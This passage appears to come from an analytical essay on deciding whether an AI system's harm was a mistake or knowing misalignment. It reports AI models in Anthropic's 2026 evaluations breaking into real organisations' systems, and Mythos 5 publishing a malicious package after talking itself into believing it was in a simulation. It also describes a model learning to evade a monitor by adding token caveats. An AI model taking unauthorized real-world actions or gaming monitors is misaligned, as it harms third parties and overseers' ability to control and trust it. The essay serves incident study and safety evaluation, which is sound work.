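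A narrower reading keeps the two categories apart by counting an intrinsic reason only if it favours the harmful output, as a bias, a goal or a learned preference does. A mere lack of ability does not count. This fits the paper's own misalignment scenarios, which all contain something that pushes the system towards the harm. The investigator can also test for such a reason. The assistant mentions drug C's meal instructions in 50 drafts out of 100 and the interaction in 4. This could mean that it avoids alarming content, or equally that timetables in the training data seldom discuss interactions. To tell which, the investigator could add a pair of medicines whose interaction only changes the taste of food. If the assistant mentions this harmless interaction in 40 drafts, it can bring up interactions unprompted, and avoidance becomes more likely. If it mentions the harmless interaction in only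 4, it probably doesn't check for interactions of any kind.

Some cases will stay mixed, since a preference for brevity mildly encourages leaving things out. Shah and colleagues describe their risk areas as neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive, and expect developers to combine remedies when a case belongs to more than one area.

### What changes with the label

If the omission counts as a mistake, the main part of Google DeepMind's plan does not cover it. Shah and colleagues leave mistakes aside because they expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to work about as well on AI errors as on human ones. The assistant's developer could give the model current drug information, train it further in pharmacology, or add an automatic check (a *shield*) that looks up all fifteen pairs of drugs in a database.

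These repairs could fail if the assistant leaves out dangers because training rewarded it for sounding reassuring. The database would catch dangerous pairs of drugs, but the assistant might still play down symptoms or side effects. More capability could make its omissions harder to spot. The developer would instead have to find out what the raters rewarded, improve oversight and retrain the model. In the meantime, the developer would have to treat the model as what Shah and colleagues call an "untrusted insider".

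They also warn against using a monitor's verdicts to train the model, because the model may learn to hide the bad behaviour. For example, an assistant trained until a monitor stopped flagging missing warnings might learn to end every timetable with "ask your doctor if unsure", which could avoid being flagged without giving the carer the missing warning.

### How sure the investigator has to be

The team usually has to act before it is certain which label is right. Let *p* be the investigator's probability that the system caused the harm knowingly. *C*_false is the loss from treating a mistake as knowing harm, which leads to unnecessary retraining and delays the real repair. *C*_miss is the loss from treating knowing harm as a mistake, which leaves a system that knowingly harms people in use.

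If the team treats the harm as knowing, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*_false. If it treats the harm as a mistake, its expected cost is *p* × *C*_miss. Treating the harm as knowing is cheaper when

*p* × *C*_miss > (1 − *p*) × *C*_false,

which rearranges to

*p* > *C*_false / (*C*_false + *C*_miss).

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. The team should then act as though the model knowingly caused the harm whenever the probability that it did is above 10%, even when the team thinks a mistake is far more likely.

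Comparing this 10% with the assistant's 4% retrieval probability can't show that the omission was a mistake, because *p* measures the investigator's uncertainty about one event, while the 4% measures how often the assistant produces a warning. The two can even move in opposite directions. An assistant that withheld warnings on purpose might include one in 0 drafts out of 100, and the rate would be low because of what it knew.

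To estimate *p*, the investigator could start from the 62.5% chance that the assistant represented the interaction in a draft without a warning. If the investigator also thinks there is a 5% chance that the assistant, having represented the interaction, omitted the warning on purpose, then *p* is about 3% (0.625 × 0.05), and the omission counts as a mistake. Suppose the test with the harmless interaction then suggests avoidance, and the investigator judges its result ten times as likely if the assistant was withholding the warning than if it wasn't. The odds rise from about 0.032 to 0.32, which makes *p* about 24%. The team should now treat the harm as knowing, although the retrieval probability is still 4%.

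A team also has more than two options, and each has its own downsides. The figures below are invented, and each row measures the downsides in its own unit.

| Response | Cost if the harm was a mistake | Cost of not responding if it was knowing | Respond when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor timetables more closely | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| Review and correct what the raters rewarded | 1 | 9 | 10% |
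| Withdraw the assistant from all uses | 1 | 1 | 50% |

At 3%, only closer monitoring is worthwhile. At 24%, the team should review the rewards as well, but *p* is still too low to justify withdrawing the assistant from every use because of suspected misalignment. (The missing warnings may justify withdrawing it from timetables anyway.)

The rule also shows when further investigation is worthwhile. With losses of 1 and 9 for the two kinds of error, a test that settled the question would reduce the expected loss by 0.9 when *p* is 10%, but only by about 0.28 when *p* is about 3%. Estimating the losses is the hardest part in practice, and a team that chooses them after an incident can get almost any answer it wants.

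### What the models made of the evidence in the 2026 incidents

A real case shows how the label can change with better evidence. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) is the company's first account of its models breaking into real systems during exercises. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that three models had reached three real organisations. The fact at issue was that the targets were real. The models had to infer this from what they encountered, because the prompts had wrongly described a simulation without internet access.

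The models drew different conclusions. Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real system, and in two it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing its malicious package would be a real attack, and "NOT okay", if the internet was real. It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' clocks showed 2026 and it did not recognise genuine security certificates. An internal research model also assumed its targets were part of the exercise, but stopped when it concluded that one was real.

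Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a test). It said the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulated. This comes close to calling the incidents mistakes, since the models didn't know that a statement in the prompt was false. But Anthropic added that Mythos 5 went to lengths that fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever it believed.

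In September, Anthropic published a reassessment that classified the behaviour as misaligned. Its measurements for Mythos 5 correspond roughly to the four thresholds. Because the fact had to be inferred, the encoding row shows whether the model could infer it under favourable conditions.

| Threshold | Evidence about Mythos 5 | Did it know the systems were real? |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | Separate copies judged 79% of the command results to be signs of a real system when they saw each one alone | It could work it out |
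| Probe | A tool that describes activations in words gave a "this is real" signal in 44 of the 234 actions (19%) whose reasoning called the environment simulated | Weak signs that it did |
| Question | The share of answers that admitted possible real-world impact peaked at about 88% and later fell almost to zero | It depends on the moment |
| Use | Its reasoning clearly labelled new evidence as real in three cases, or 1% of actions | Almost never |

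The gap between 79% and 1% resembles the gap between the assistant's 90% when asked and 4% when drafting. Part of the first gap may come from asking whether a result looks real or simulated, which raises a subject the model ignored in 27% of its actions. But in another 72%, its reasoning addressed the subject and treated the results as simulated.

The 19% is harder to interpret. The tool is not a trained probe, and Anthropic warns that its output can be made up. To correct the figure as in the medication case, we would need to know how often the tool gives the same signal when the environment really is simulated. A second tool found traces of words such as "probably" at 11.6% of the positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. Both results suggest unspoken doubt, but neither is strong evidence of it.

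Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. The rate of yes answers peaked at 88% shortly after the model had committed to uploading the package, stayed near 60% for about a hundred more actions, then dropped to about 15%. It was close to zero when the model published the package more than a thousand actions later. Under the question threshold, Mythos 5 knew that it might do real harm when it chose the plan but no longer knew when it carried the plan out. Someone who traces responsibility back to an earlier choice would give more weight to that earlier knowledge.

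Admitting that something is possible is also weaker than believing it. Many of the admissions were hedges such as a "10% chance". When Anthropic asked the model why it was continuing if its actions might do harm, the model withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%.

The transcript edits described earlier are more useful than any of the four thresholds for deciding whether to call the behavior misalignment or a mistake. When Anthropic added evidence that the internet was real just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, the share of continuations in which the model noted that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at around 45%. If a mistaken belief had been the whole explanation, correcting it should have reduced the harmful actions. Unambiguous evidence did stop the model from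 uploading the package by the original route, but in 22% of the runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

Anthropic describes the two faults as biased reasoning and recklessness, and neither requires the model to have known that its targets were real. A sincere belief might not excuse the model under Google DeepMind's definition either, because that definition covers beliefs instilled by training. Shah and colleagues give the example of a trading system that is rewarded in training for profit and penalised only when it is caught trading on inside information, so it comes to see its trades as legitimate. Anthropic suggests that its models may lean towards concluding that they are in a simulation because many of their training environments are simulations. It found no single root cause, but a version of Mythos 5 given more training on respecting boundaries averaged 2.8 on a ten-point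 scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released version, so training at least affects the fault.

The other two models show why an investigator has to specify which fact the model is said to have known. Opus 4.7 said 89% of the time that its target was a real company, and 75% of the time that it had authorisation. When Anthropic asked who had granted the authorisation, it always admitted that it had none. It knew that the company was real, but apparently not that the attack was forbidden, although it could work this out when questioned.

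The July account relied on a single run of the internal research model. Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that its newest model had stopped on its own, but cautioned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison. When it later resampled from the point where the model had recognised a real company, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the continuations. The original decision to stop may therefore have been luck, and is weak evidence of how the model usually behaves.

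Anthropic's response changed along with the label. Its July measures centred on checking internet access, watching test runs and telling models which systems were in scope. By September, it was also expanding its alignment training and testing new models for the same faults before release. Under the cost rule, Anthropic could justify these steps without being sure that Mythos 5 knew its targets were real. METR, which independently evaluates AI systems, has called for investigations of serious incidents to examine which "motives" drove the behaviour and how training and deployment produced them, The Decoder reports. This is closer to searching for intrinsic reasons than to testing what the model knew. METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents itself.

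### Knowledge that someone is trying to extract

Before releasing a model, a developer also has to judge whether it holds knowledge that could help someone cause great harm, for example with a weapon. The judgment depends on how much effort it would take to extract that knowledge and whether a motivated person would make that effort, since there is no harmful output yet to explain.

Unlike the carer, a bad actor knows what to look for and can keep trying, so even an answer that appears once in 1,000 attempts may matter. The bad actor may still find it hard to recognise the right answer, which protects some kinds of knowledge better than others. Refusals provide only limited reassurance in such a rating, because a model that refuses every request fails the use threshold, but its knowledge is still available to anyone who can get round the refusals.

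The right threshold depends on what access a person has to the model. Someone who has the weights, whether published or stolen, can fine-tune the model to remove many safeguards. In Deeb and Roger's experiments, retraining recovered most of the facts that models had supposedly forgotten. The encoding threshold is therefore about right for people with the weights. If someone can only send messages, the developer can limit the number of attempts and watch for suspicious ones, so retrieval probability and elicitation effort matter more.

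Shah and colleagues account for this difference in effort in their plan. A developer can begin by trying to misuse its own model, but if it fails, a bad actor who works much harder may still succeed. The plan therefore gives the *red team*, the people who attack the model as a test, advantages such as full knowledge of the safeguards or looser safeguards. The developer can then argue that the model is safe by showing either that it lacks the dangerous capability or that the safeguards around the capability withstood the red team. Researchers can measure how hard it is to reach a capability, but Shah and colleagues say they need more research to relate that difficulty to the overall risk.

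A rating can also go out of date even if the weights don't change. Shah and colleagues point out that outsiders might discover a better elicitation method that works through ordinary access to a released model. Users would then gain abilities that had never passed a safety test. A developer therefore needs a margin between what its own testers can extract and the level it considers dangerous.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, sets a similar standard for the models that pose the greatest risks. The code is voluntary, and developers can use it to show compliance with the AI Act. Those who sign it commit to matching the elicitation abilities of the misusers in each risk scenario, and to reducing the chance that a model hides its abilities during testing. Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI tries to approximate the high end of the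 elicitation it expects from people who want to misuse a model. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 called for testing models without safety training and allowing for the fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use. Companies revise these policies often, so the versions named here may differ from the rules in force in late 2026.

### One threshold or several

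There are good reasons to use a single threshold for "knew". If the word means one thing in a safety rating and another in an incident report, readers will confuse the two meanings, and if companies use it differently, outsiders can't compare them. A fixed threshold would also stop a developer from choosing one after an incident, when it has a reason to pick whichever makes the harm count as a mistake rather than misalignment.

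Any single threshold would fail badly at one of the two tasks. The encoding threshold suits a model whose weights may reach people who would misuse them, but it would make most ordinary lapses look like misalignment. The use threshold would avoid that, but it would rate a model full of dangerous knowledge as safe as long as the model refused to share it. The probe threshold is a compromise between the two, but it can flag information that had no effect on what the model did, and it can miss knowledge that appears only after fine-tuning. Even for a single incident, the harm from a wrong judgment depends on whether the response is extra monitoring or withdrawing a product.

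The better answer to the worry about convenient choices is to set the threshold for each purpose in advance and publish the measurements with the verdict. In the medication case, the developer would have to report that the assistant described the interaction in 90 of 100 direct answers and warned of it in 4 of 100 drafts. A reader who rejected the developer's threshold could apply a different one to the same figures.
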